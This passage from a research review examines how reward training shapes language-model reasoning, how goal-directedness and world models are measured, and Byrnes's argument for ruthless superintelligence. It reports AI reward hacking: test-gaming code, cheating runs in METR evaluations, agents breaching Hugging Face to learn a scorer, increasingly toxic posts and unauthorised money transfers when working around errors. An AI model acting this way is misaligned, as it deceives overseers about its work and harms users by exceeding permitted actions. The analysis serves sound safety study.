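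Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows. However, their hybrid depends on the trained model throughout, and they fitted their changes to the base model so that it would reproduce the trained model's next tokens. The experiment is good evidence that a base model can carry out the steps. But choosing the right step at the right time is a large part of solving a hard problem, so learning to do this could be a substantial new ability.

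The same method recovered only about 11% of the gap for models that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Yue and colleagues also found that imitating a stronger model can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. But DeepSeek-R1 itself learned from reward, and these results leave open how much of what it passed on came from its own pretraining. They therefore don't show that only imitation creates new abilities.

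### Evidence that reward adds more

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the newest test of these ideas, found that sharpening is not enough on harder problems. On 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, reward training raised the success rate of a model with 4 billion parameters from 10.0% to 19.3%. Karan and Du's sampler gave no consistent improvement on these problems, although it improved results by 2 to 4 percentage points on the easier MATH500 set.

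Part of the problem may be the sampler rather than the base model, and a better sampler might find more correct answers. The AIME answers were long, and the share that ended without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4% with the sampler. Zhang and colleagues also limited every answer to 8,192 tokens.

They then let the base model write most of each answer, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Using the base model's first choice at those positions recovered much less, so the improvement came mainly from what the trained model chose.

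All of these mixed answers began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Making the base model start with that word alone raised its success rate to 13.2%, an increase that accounted for about 35% of the total gain. The trained model also wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. Inserting reflective words by fixed rules did not give the same benefit as the trained model's later choices, since a word that prompts a check is useful only where there is something to check.

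Longer training may also matter. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), short training mostly improved the format of answers, and sustained training added a modest improvement in reasoning. However, when one small base model got 64 attempts at each of the 29 problems that only its reward-trained version had solved, it solved them all. Cai and colleagues cite other work in which longer, carefully controlled training did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

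*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reward can create a new ability by making the simpler skills it combines more reliable. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If reward training on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it would solve the whole problem 12% of the time.

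A model that learns from easier problems may also change how it answers harder ones. This limits an argument in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that reward training cannot make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. The argument holds if the model trains only on problems it always fails.

Reinforcement learning could add more to a language model when the model uses tools. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions by searching a small collection of texts. Some questions required searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 81 out of 100 such questions and the starting model solved 77. The trained model solved five questions that the starting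 model had missed, and missed one that the starting model had solved.

Zhai and colleagues take this as evidence that reward expanded what the model could do, but six changes would split at least this unevenly about 22% of the time if training had no real effect. Their comparison with imitation is stronger evidence. A model trained to copy expert searches on the same 200 training questions solved only 73. Of the questions that only one of the two models ever solved, the reward-trained model solved nine and the imitation-trained model solved one.

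The largest gains came from combining reward with imitation. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues identified problems at the edge of a model's ability, showed it a stronger model's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then trained it by reward. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. The worked solutions gave the models successes to build on, so we can't credit the whole gain to reward.

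Pretraining seems to supply most of the individual reasoning steps in these models, and training with reward greatly improves how the models choose and combine those steps. The models have at most 32 billion parameters, and much larger models with more reward training could have learned more from it.

### A thin layer of consequentialism

Some people who expect dangerous AI to come from reinforcement learning and planning regard current language models as mainly imitators, with only a thin layer of consequentialism on top. They think a model gets both its competence and its generally friendly behaviour from the human behaviour it has learned to predict. Reward then makes it somewhat more inclined to choose whatever leads to a good result. They expect a later kind of AI, which gets most of its competence from reinforcement learning and planning, to be much more ruthless.

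Rewards carry little information, which gives this view some support. A model trained on a very large sample of its own ungraded answers would on average stay the same, because it already produces those answers at the rates found in the sample. Anything it learns in reward training must therefore come from the grades. Each grade carries at most one bit, enough to answer one yes-or-no question, even if the model wrote 6,000 tokens to get it. In pretraining, by contrast, the model can learn from every token.

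In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, replacing just 4% of the base model's tokens almost doubled the success rate and the length of the answers, because the base model continued from each replaced token. A few tokens can therefore redirect a whole answer, so the 96% that came from the base model don't show that reinforcement learning adds only a thin layer.

Reward training could therefore change little about a model and still determine what the model pursues. The changes may also grow, since developers can keep adding reward training. Viewing reward training as a thin layer is more useful for explaining where a model's skills came from than for predicting what the model will do when imitation and reward favour different actions.

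### Three explanations of cheating

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the intended task, as the boat-racing agent did. Verifiable rewards remove one weakness because there is no human rater to flatter, and *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* says that they prevent reward hacking effectively. But a verifier checks only what its designers specified. A mathematics verifier gives full reward to a correct guess, and a programming verifier gives full reward to code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs.

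A model might write such code for a user for at least three reasons. It may be repeating a trick that earned reward in training, without pursuing anything. If the user wrote "make the tests pass", it may have adopted this as its goal. Or it may be trying to work out what will be rewarded and choosing the code for that reason. These explanations predict different behaviour when circumstances change.

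| Change | Learned habit | Goal taken from the prompt | Search for reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for code that works on all inputs and says the tests don't matter | The model may keep using the trick | It stops using the trick | It stops only if it expects honest work to score better |
| The model learns that a reviewer, not the tests, will set the score | It may keep using the trick | It keeps trying to pass the tests | It tries to please the reviewer |
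| A new and unfamiliar way to cheat appears | It probably misses it | It may use it to pass the tests | It looks for it |

A model could also combine these, for instance by using a learned trick to pursue a goal given in the prompt. Measuring goal-directedness in both the model's internals and its behavior would provide stronger evidence, but simple changes to the prompt can rule out some explanations.

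*Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) uses Machiavelli, a set of text adventure games, to compare reward-trained agents with agents that act at random. At each step, an agent reads a scene and picks an action from a list, and it earns reward for reaching goals in the story. The reward-trained agents behaved less ethically than the random ones, did less to avoid gaining power, and paid less attention to other characters' wellbeing.

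Gaining power is often a means to other goals, so this result fits the idea that reward favours such means. But habit would also explain it, because some of the rewarded goals require harm, such as killing a particular character, and training strengthens whatever actions led to those goals. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of training by reward from that of competence, because random agents are bad at pursuing anything. A better control would be an agent that reached the same goals by imitating people.

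In one of the same games, a language-model agent recognised that killing a character would achieve one of its goals, but it chose another action because its prompt told it to behave ethically. A fixed habit of taking rewarded actions would not explain that choice.

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what models can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. It calls this the model's time horizon. In June 2026, METR reported that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how runs in which the model cheated are counted, and it did not consider the figures robust. Counting these runs as successes makes the model look more capable, while counting them as failures may hide work it could have done honestly. Neither method shows whether the model cheated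 out of habit, because it read the task as asking for a passing result, or because it was seeking a high score.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. METR concluded that August that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the test was scored. This fits a search for reward better than most examples do. But an agent whose goal is to do well on the test would also have a reason to find out how it is scored, even if the agent had no interest in reward elsewhere. Developers also train models on many scored tasks, so looking for the scorer could have become a habit. To separate these explanations, one could give similar agents a task with no score and see whether they still looked for one.

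### Optimisation without a training signal

A language model can optimise for an objective even while its weights stay fixed. Pan calls one form of this in-context reward hacking. It happens when a model's outputs affect the world, the results return to the model as new text, and the model uses them to improve its next outputs. Over several rounds, the model scores higher on its objective, but harmful side effects also increase.

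Suppose a model writes posts for a company and sees how many people respond to each. If slightly angrier posts get more responses, it may write the next ones in the same tone. The posts can become steadily more hostile through small revisions, even though nobody asked for anger. This loop works much like the robot-arm planner that tries movements and refines the better ones. But here real readers supply the scores, so the model doesn't need to predict how they will respond.

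In Pan's experiments, posts by OpenAI's GPT-4 became more engaging and more toxic over successive rounds, even when the prompt told the model to avoid toxic posts. Among Anthropic's Claude 3 models, the larger ones showed the effect more strongly. Competition between four agents running on GPT-4 also increased engagement and toxicity.

The feedback can change the model's approach as well as its wording. Pan tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks with simulated tools that sometimes returned errors. Both models could use the error messages to find another way to finish the task, but they took more unsafe actions as they tried to get around more errors. For example, an agent that can't pay a bill because an account is empty might move money from another account without asking. This persistence is useful for getting past faults but dangerous when the obstacle is there to protect someone.

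GPT-4's earlier training by reward may have made it better at responding to feedback. But nothing rewarded it for engagement during these experiments, so a goal taken from the prompt explains the toxic posts more simply than pursuit of the score used in training, especially if the model judges its own toxicity poorly. Because the effect builds up over rounds, a test of a single answer can miss it. Pan therefore recommends testing models over more cycles of feedback.

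## Detecting goals and world models in a trained system

An observer can predict the delivery robot's moves by assuming that it wants the parcel at E, but this does not reveal how the robot chooses them. Researchers have tried to measure how well a goal explains a system's behavior, and to learn how it chooses its actions by examining its internal workings.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

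In what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, we predict a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, and expecting it to act on those beliefs to achieve those goals. For Dennett, we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict it, however it works inside.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. They pick a utility function U and work out how a system that pursues it would behave, without assuming that the system is good at it. For a single choice, the predicted probability of action a in situation s is

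π_β(a | s) = exp(β U(a, s)) / Σ exp(β U(b, s))

U(a, s) is the expected utility of the action, and the sum covers all available actions b. The number β expresses how reliably the system pursues U. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it takes the best action more and more often. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k)]

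where k is the number of available actions and the average covers the actions that the system actually takes. The score is high if assuming that the system pursues U predicts its actions much better than chance does.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1. If the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's actions is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 if each direction is given a probability of 0.5. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

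All three delivery robots and the table of moves copied from a planner score 0.69 with respect to return, because each always picks the better of two moves at A.

The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies in a small grid with a cliff and widened the goal area. As the area grew, more policies did well, so success was weaker evidence of pursuing a goal, and the best policy's score with respect to the true reward fell. The score stayed high when they instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy. The policy always went to the nearest part of the goal area, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted it better than the true reward did.

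### Why many utility functions fit

Adding 10 to every value of a utility function leaves its predictions unchanged, and so does multiplying every value by 2 if β is adjusted to match. These changes are harmless, but a utility function can also reward the actions themselves. Any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the action it takes in each situation and 0 to all others, but that function only restates the behaviour. For example, a robot that drives in circles perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards driving in circles.

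MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by deciding in advance what the utility function may depend on, such as where the parcels end up. The score then depends on that decision, so a system pursuing something nobody thought to include can get a low score.

Restricting the function to outcomes still leaves several candidates. The robot passes through D on its way to E, so its moves are consistent with both wanting to be at D and wanting the parcel. More generally, MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state, the system will appear at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. An agent pursuing a long-term goal will therefore also appear to pursue short-term ones.

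The score covers only the situations in which someone observed the system. During training, the CoinRun agent would have scored the same for reaching the coin as for reaching the end of the level, because the coin was always at the end.

### Separating a goal from an ability

A system can also miss a goal because it lacks the ability to reach it. To account for this, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. Their tasks require gathering information, making a mental effort and carrying out a plan. They test each model on the subtasks separately, estimate how well it could do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compare that estimate with its actual performance.

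Suppose a model has to find the heaviest of ten parcels using unreliable scales. Separate tests show that it can take repeated readings, average them and compare the results. Using these abilities would let it find the right parcel 90% of the time. If it instead weighs each parcel once, guesses, and is right 60% of the time, the 30-percentage-point gap comes from not using abilities it has.

Everitt and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested were not fully goal-directed in this sense. The method works only when a task divides into subtasks whose results predict performance on the whole, and many real tasks do not divide this way. It also measures pursuit of a goal that the experimenter supplies, so a low score could mean that the model gives up easily or that it is pursuing something else.

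### A language model's map of a maze

A system may also act on a false belief. If the delivery robot heads for B, it may prefer the smaller parcel, or it may want the larger one and have a map that wrongly shows that parcel at B. We need to know what the map shows to tell these explanations apart.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such a map inside GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model read a grid written as text, reasoned, and chose one move at a time towards a goal square. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and in layout from open floors to mazes.

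The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door made getting a key an intermediate goal, the model fetched the key and reached the final goal every time.

When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. In another test, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model collected that key in 67.3% of runs. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

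They then trained a probe to read the contents of each square from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The probe was right for about 70% of squares. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but was poor at finding walls.

This let them check the model's mistakes against its own apparent map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one, so many mistakes could come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But there are only four possible moves, so a wrong move will sometimes look right by chance if the decoded map misplaces the goal. Across all moves, an average of 82.5% were right on the decoded map, compared with about 87% on the real grid, which may mean that the probe missed information the model was using.

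A separate decoder predicted the model's next ten moves all at once from its activations. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterward, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, it got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing, though a fair baseline is probably higher because an agent crossing a grid often repeats a direction. For sequences of five or more moves, the decoder did better before the reasoning than after it, so the reasoning seems to shift the activations towards the next step.

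The evidence is weakest on causation. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with those from a grid in which the model or the goal was in a different position. This changed the model's choice of move only when they replaced every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Replacing a single layer at the places where the probes had decoded the map had no effect. The study shows that the model's activations contain information about the maze and its upcoming moves, but not that the model uses the decoded map to choose those moves.

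### What a general agent must contain

Behaviour can reveal a world model if we already know the goal. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) recovers the model from the policy and the goal.

The theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal and then acts in an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent observes everything, the rules never change, and every state is reachable from every other. Each goal is either a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between two such sequences. For each of these goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

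Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The theorem guarantees that someone who can only query the agent's policy can calculate an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075. If the failure rate δ is 0.9, the limit rises to 0.22, but it falls back to 0.075 if the agent has that same failure rate on goals with n = 901 steps. With n at 2, the guarantee is almost useless.

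The proof works by offering the agent bets about its environment. Suppose the delivery robot can press a button that opens a gate 70% of the time. We ask it to press the button ten times, returning to the button after each press, and to aim for one of two results. Either the gate opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The robot must choose one at the start, and its choice shows which result it is more likely to achieve.

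| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | more than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | more than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | at most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | at most 8 |

A perfect robot switches at r = 7, the median number of openings. This places the probability that the gate opens between about 0.65 and 0.74, without anyone having to observe the gate. With 100 presses, the same method narrows the range to about one percentage point. A robot that only has to do half as well as the best possible could choose wrongly at r = 6 or 7, where the two options have fairly similar chances of success, but not at 5 or 8, so its switch gives a wider range. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

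Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The average error still shrank at roughly the rate in the formula as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

A second theorem covers agents that pursue only goals they can achieve with their next action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy reveals nothing about the exact probabilities, because the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work.

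### Containing a model without searching it

The theorem shows that the policy contains predictive information, but not that the agent uses it to search. If the table of moves copied from a planner covered every state and every goal, we could use the same bets to recover the same probabilities from it. The table would then contain a world model in the theorem's sense, but an agent using it would still only look up answers. Richens and colleagues say that their result does not establish that an agent uses its model to plan.

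They also conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. This holds if it means that a general agent's policy must contain the information. It does not rule out training such an agent by a model-free method, which is how the Sokoban network acquired its partial model. The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent with a single goal, so the Q-learning robot can keep fetching its parcel without its policy containing the probabilities of anything else.

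Richens and colleagues point out that the good regulator theorem of 1970 proves only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller always responds to the same state in the same way. A controller that gave the same response to every state would meet this condition, so the theorem does not prove, despite its reputation, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues' own theorem requires an agent to succeed at many different goals, and this variety exposes the probabilities.

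It remains unclear what an agent must learn when it sees only part of its environment, as real agents do. The method also recovers how the world works rather than how the agent believes it works. An agent with a detailed but wrong model might fail too many goals for the theorem to apply.

### Predicting an agent's next moves

If a system plans, its internals should help an observer predict its actions. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) tested this on four agents that play Sokoban. Two, MuZero and Thinker, search with a learned model. The others are a DRC network and IMPALA, an ordinary model-free agent that the researchers classed as non-planning.

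For each agent, a separate network learned to predict the agent's next five moves, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. Given just the current position and move, the network predicted MuZero correctly 40% of the time. When it was also given the line of play that MuZero's search had visited most, it was correct 87% of the time. Access to Thinker's plans improved predictions of Thinker by a similar amount.

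The internal activations of DRC and IMPALA helped the predictor only moderately. Bush and colleagues later found readable plans in a DRC network, so a moderate gain does not rule out a plan. It also does not show that there is one, since IMPALA's activations helped too. The activations may just describe the current position in a form that is easier for the predictor to use.

The explicit planners' advantage is also partly due to Chung and colleagues training MuZero's model to predict the picture of the level, which the original MuZero did not do. An observer reading its plans could therefore see where the player would be.

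Another way to predict an agent is to run a copy of it in a simulator. With an accurate learned simulator, this worked better for DRC and IMPALA than reading the plans did for MuZero and Thinker. When the researchers made the simulators worse, for example by shrinking them or adding randomness to the game, predictions of moves based on simulated runs generally lost more accuracy than those based on plans. A planner tends to follow its plan even if the plan rests on a poor forecast, whereas a copied agent may behave oddly in a simulated position unlike any it has met.

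Chung and colleagues also coloured one empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it within five moves. The activations of DRC and IMPALA did not help with this prediction, probably because the colour made no difference to reward and the networks ignored it. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) argues that goals shape descriptions of the world in this way. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat all routes there as the same, but someone who also wants coffee has to distinguish the routes that pass a café. If this is right, an agent may record only what matters to its goal, so an engineer cannot count on finding everything of interest in its model.

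### The case against an objective measure

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that none of these methods can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their main reason is that the same behaviour fits many descriptions. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, anything edible, or cheese now but not tomorrow. The experimenter chooses which descriptions to compare, and the score depends on that choice.

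They also object to how the measures model the world. If a grid contains no cheese, wandering at random works as well as any other way of getting cheese, so MEG gives every mouse in that grid a score of 0, even one that would run to cheese elsewhere. If two mice compete for one piece, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

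Rajcic and Søgaard argue that examining a system's internals does not solve the problem, because two systems can pursue the same goal through quite different internal processes, and a goal can depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse may have learned to look for yellow things and find cheese only because the yellow things around it are cheese. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes the fit between a system and an observer's model of it, but accept that such measures can still be useful.

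Some of these difficulties concern calculation or missing evidence. MacDermott and colleagues recommend reading a low score as a lack of evidence, so a score of 0 in an empty grid means that the grid offers no evidence about whether the system pursues cheese. An experimenter can add cheese to the grid and measure again.

Interventions test the objection more severely. Bush and colleagues could usually reroute the Sokoban player by altering the plan in the network's memory. They chose what to look for, but that choice could not have caused their changes to reroute the player. The existence of a plan that guides the network's moves is as objective as any other fact about how the network operates.

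The same experiments do not identify a single goal, because the altered routes are compatible with aiming to put boxes on targets, to finish the level or to earn reward. Further tests can distinguish between some such descriptions, as moving the coin did in CoinRun, but there will always be finer distinctions that have not been tested. Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that no measurement yields a uniquely correct statement of a system's goal. But narrower questions, such as whether the agent will still run right when the coin is on the left, have objective answers.

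Their own experiment adds little support. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and found that another network could not identify the task from the raw weights. But the small networks only classified points and did not pursue goals. Raw weights are also a poor place to look, because many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. The probes that succeeded in Sokoban used activations from the running network instead.

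Rajcic and Søgaard draw a better argument from recent work on mice. Some mouse brain cells track progress through a task, and the mice do not seem to need an explicit representation of the goal. The Sokoban network may be similar, since nobody has found a separate score for each complete plan. Researchers who look for a goal as a single item inside a system could miss it even when the system plans.

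### The form and content of a goal

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, offer a way to define the target of such a search. They borrow the distinction between form and meaning from linguistics. "Half past three in the afternoon" and "15:30" differ in form but mean the same thing. In reinforcement learning, they treat the reward function as a goal's form and a preference for some ways of behaving over others as its meaning. Doubling every reward in the parcel example changes the returns from 8 and 2 to 16 and 4, but the robot should still go to E.

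Some preferences have no reward function of the usual kind, in which each reward depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose the robot goes down two corridors in turn and may keep left or right in each. Its owner doesn't mind which side it uses, as long as it uses the same side in both. The rewards would have to satisfy

L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂ both greater than L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂

where L₁ is the reward for keeping left in the first corridor, and so on. This is impossible, because the two acceptable returns and the two unacceptable ones add up to the same total. Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that the problem is general. The owner could solve it here by letting the second reward depend on which side the robot used in the first corridor.

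Because of this distinction, finding a number that works like a reward in a trained system does not establish what the system prefers. The instruction to reach the goal square gave GPT-OSS-20B a goal in one form, but the model's detours to useless keys suggest that its preferences differed from the instruction. MEG similarly gives the same score to a mouse that always runs to the cheese and one that always runs away, and only the sign of β shows that their preferences are opposite.

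Abel and Ho also stress that goals combine with each other and with new knowledge. The devaluation experiments test whether a rat combines its goal with new knowledge about the food. Combining goals is different from combining behaviours. A rat might learn one route to a large cheese that passes a small blue cheese on the left, and another that passes a small pink cheese on the right. If it averages the two routes, it walks straight up the middle and misses both small cheeses. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals and then work out a new route.

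An experimenter could run the same test on a trained network by teaching it the two tasks separately and then giving it both at once. A network that only blended its learned routes would fail, even if it looked goal-directed on each task alone.

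## The argument that only outcome-driven search goes beyond human data

To collect all three cheeses, the rat has to find a route that nobody trained it to take. A scientist working on a new theory has a larger problem of the same kind, with no solution to copy. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI modelled on the human brain, argues that a system can keep solving such problems on its own only if something selects its actions for their results. If he is right, developers who want machines that invent things by themselves will end up building outcome-driven ones, because imitation won't be enough.

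### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, is concerned with artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that could run innovative companies for years or invent new scientific fields without help. His argument runs as follows:

1. A system that chose its actions at random would almost never achieve such things, so there must be some explanation of how it finds the right actions.
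2. Only two explanations work in practice. One is consequentialism, where the system in effect has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. The other is imitation of people who already know what to do.
3. Imitation cannot take a system arbitrarily far beyond what people have done.
4. A system that goes that far must therefore draw on consequentialism.

The claim that success needs an explanation is hard to dispute. If a project takes 100 decisions and only one of ten options works each time, random choice succeeds once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts.

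Byrnes thinks language models get almost all their abilities from imitation, and cites some of the studies that credit pretraining with most of their reasoning. He therefore expects that either language models will keep relying mainly on imitation and some other kind of AI will eventually become superintelligent instead, or someone will change language models so that they draw fully on consequentialism. He thinks a new kind of AI is more likely, but expects the resulting AI to be ruthless by default in both cases.

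He uses "consequentialism" to describe where a method's power comes from, so a method can qualify without being a perfectly rational agent. For example, a chess program that often blunders still finds its good moves through search. His term covers model-based planning and most reinforcement learning, including even the Q-learning robot, so it is much broader than consequentialist planning.

### Searching for states that score well

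An earlier form of the argument appears in a written debate from September 2021 between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. Ngo thought it was plausible that an AI could understand the world far better than people do without being much of an agent. Yudkowsky replied that many of the relevant problems are searches. One function gives the result of each state, another scores that result, and the solver looks for a state with a high score. In the parcel example, the states are routes, the map gives the result of each, and the return is the score.

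Yudkowsky also argued that following rules is a poor substitute for search. In a complicated world, even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour, and a rulebook that produced this behaviour would have to be enormous. If the right move depends on 30 yes-or-no facts about the streets, a complete rulebook could need about a billion entries, whereas a planner needs only a map and a way to score routes. But a neural network such as Leela's can use shortcuts that work across many cases, so it doesn't need a separate entry for each.

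Like Byrnes, Yudkowsky did not require the search to happen at the moment of choice. When a cat fails to catch a mouse, the failure slightly adjusts its brain, and the cat later responds by looking up the adjusted patterns. These patterns help it catch mice because earlier successes and failures shaped them. Yudkowsky said the cat contains bits and pieces of consequentialism, even where nobody could find a search in progress.

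Ngo asked whether a poet who plans only a few words ahead is searching, since the finished poem can still be very good. Yudkowsky answered that planning is only one way to succeed at search. His examples included an imaginary time machine that has no mind but outputs whatever will lead to the most paperclips. When Ngo asked why a planning system could not be non-consequentialist, Yudkowsky replied that a plan is a path through time to an outcome, so the work of planning is consequentialist no matter what system does it.

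This makes the claim very hard to refute, because anything that reliably produces working plans counts. The table of moves copied from a planner also outputs a path to the parcel, but it would be useless in a new town. To know what a system can do there, we still need to know how it finds its plans.

A more recent version, the "thinking loop", describes the process inside a single mind. An actor proposes a plan, a model predicts its outcome, and a critic judges the outcome. If the plan isn't good enough, the actor proposes another. For example, one old puzzle is to cut a hole in a sheet of paper big enough to climb through. Someone new to the puzzle can't solve it from habit, but can imagine different cuts and reject those that fail, until they find a zigzag that opens the sheet into a long loop.

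The loop helps to explain why looking ahead works better than habit on unfamiliar problems. A formula can also give the action that leads to a desired result. If a motor moves a gripper 3 cm for each volt, a robot that needs to move it 9 cm can divide 9 by 3 and apply 3 volts. But few problems in business or science are simple enough to solve this way.

### Are there only two sources?

When a reader asked how he knew there were only two explanations, Byrnes replied that people have been thinking about this for decades and that these are the only two methods known to work. He later added that conventional programming can also do impressive things, though he doubts it would lead to superintelligence. His reply is a reasonable observation about the field so far, but it is weaker support for a prediction about every future method, particularly as he expects superintelligence to come from a kind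 of AI nobody has invented yet.

Byrnes counts natural selection, which produced wings and eyes without imitation or prediction, as very slow consequentialist learning rather than a third source. The relevant consequence is whether an organism reproduces, which he says provides at most one bit of information per lifetime. A commenter points out that the number of offspring also matters, so the figure should be a few bits.

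Arbital, by contrast, calls natural selection pseudoconsequentialist because it makes no forecasts. The argument's conclusion depends on what "consequentialism" means. If it means any process that keeps what worked, natural selection fits, and it becomes plausible that a system with nobody to copy must use consequentialism. But then the argument shows only that something must select for results. It doesn't show that the finished system will have desires about the future, because natural selection has none and a spider may have none either. If consequentialism means searching for actions by their predicted outcomes, the conclusion is much more informative about the system, but natural selection is then a third source, alongside copying and consequentialism.

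A result can also depend on both sources. If a language model learns the steps of a long proof from people, and training by reward makes it reliable enough to finish the proof, neither source alone explains the result. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Jason Wei says that you have to imitate at first, but must learn from your own attempts if you want to beat the teacher.

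Byrnes can accept mixtures of imitation and reinforcement learning, because he expects imitation to contribute less as a system moves further from human data, until it hardly matters. He distinguishes this contribution from the amount of computing power spent on each kind of training. Developers could spend most of their computing power on reinforcement learning while the model still got most of its abilities from pretraining.

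Imitation can take a system somewhat beyond the people it copies. Suppose three doctors make independent diagnoses and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right 78% of the time, so a network that learned to give the most common diagnosis would beat every doctor it learned from. It would do better still with more doctors. But it would misdiagnose any disease that most of them get wrong, and it would not discover a treatment that none of them has tried.

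### What prediction can discover

Predictive learning can find regularities that nobody has described. V-JEPA 2 learned from video how scenes tend to change, without copying anyone's explanation or receiving any reward. One of Byrnes's commenters suggests that people learn in a similar way from observations that surprise them. This kind of learning seems to be neither imitation nor a very dangerous kind of consequentialism.

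The best reply is that prediction improves a system's beliefs but doesn't choose its actions. V-JEPA 2's model, for example, still needed a planner to choose the robot arm's movements. On this view, the argument is about how a system finds what to do, and predictive learning provides knowledge that either imitation or search can use.

The division between prediction and search is less clear when nearly all the difficulty lies in prediction. Suppose a network learns from measured samples to predict an alloy's strength from its recipe, and a program then ranks 10,000 untested recipes by predicted strength. The program is searching for a good outcome, but only by sorting a list. The hard part was learning to predict strength, so it would be misleading to credit the discovery mainly to the search.

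No such list exists for proofs or scientific theories, so something has to generate the candidates. Scientists also have to decide what to measure. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2021 that designing an experiment means searching for a set-up whose results would distinguish between hypotheses. He accepted that an AI that only analysed data collected by others would lack an important part of this, and might be less dangerous than one that did active science. So prediction can produce discoveries, but a system that ran a whole research programme would also need a way to choose its next experiment.

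### The sealed box

Byrnes uses a thought experiment to explain what he means by going arbitrarily far beyond human data. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asks whether they would develop new sciences and technologies comparable to what people have developed since 30,000 BC. He thinks language models as we know them could not do this.

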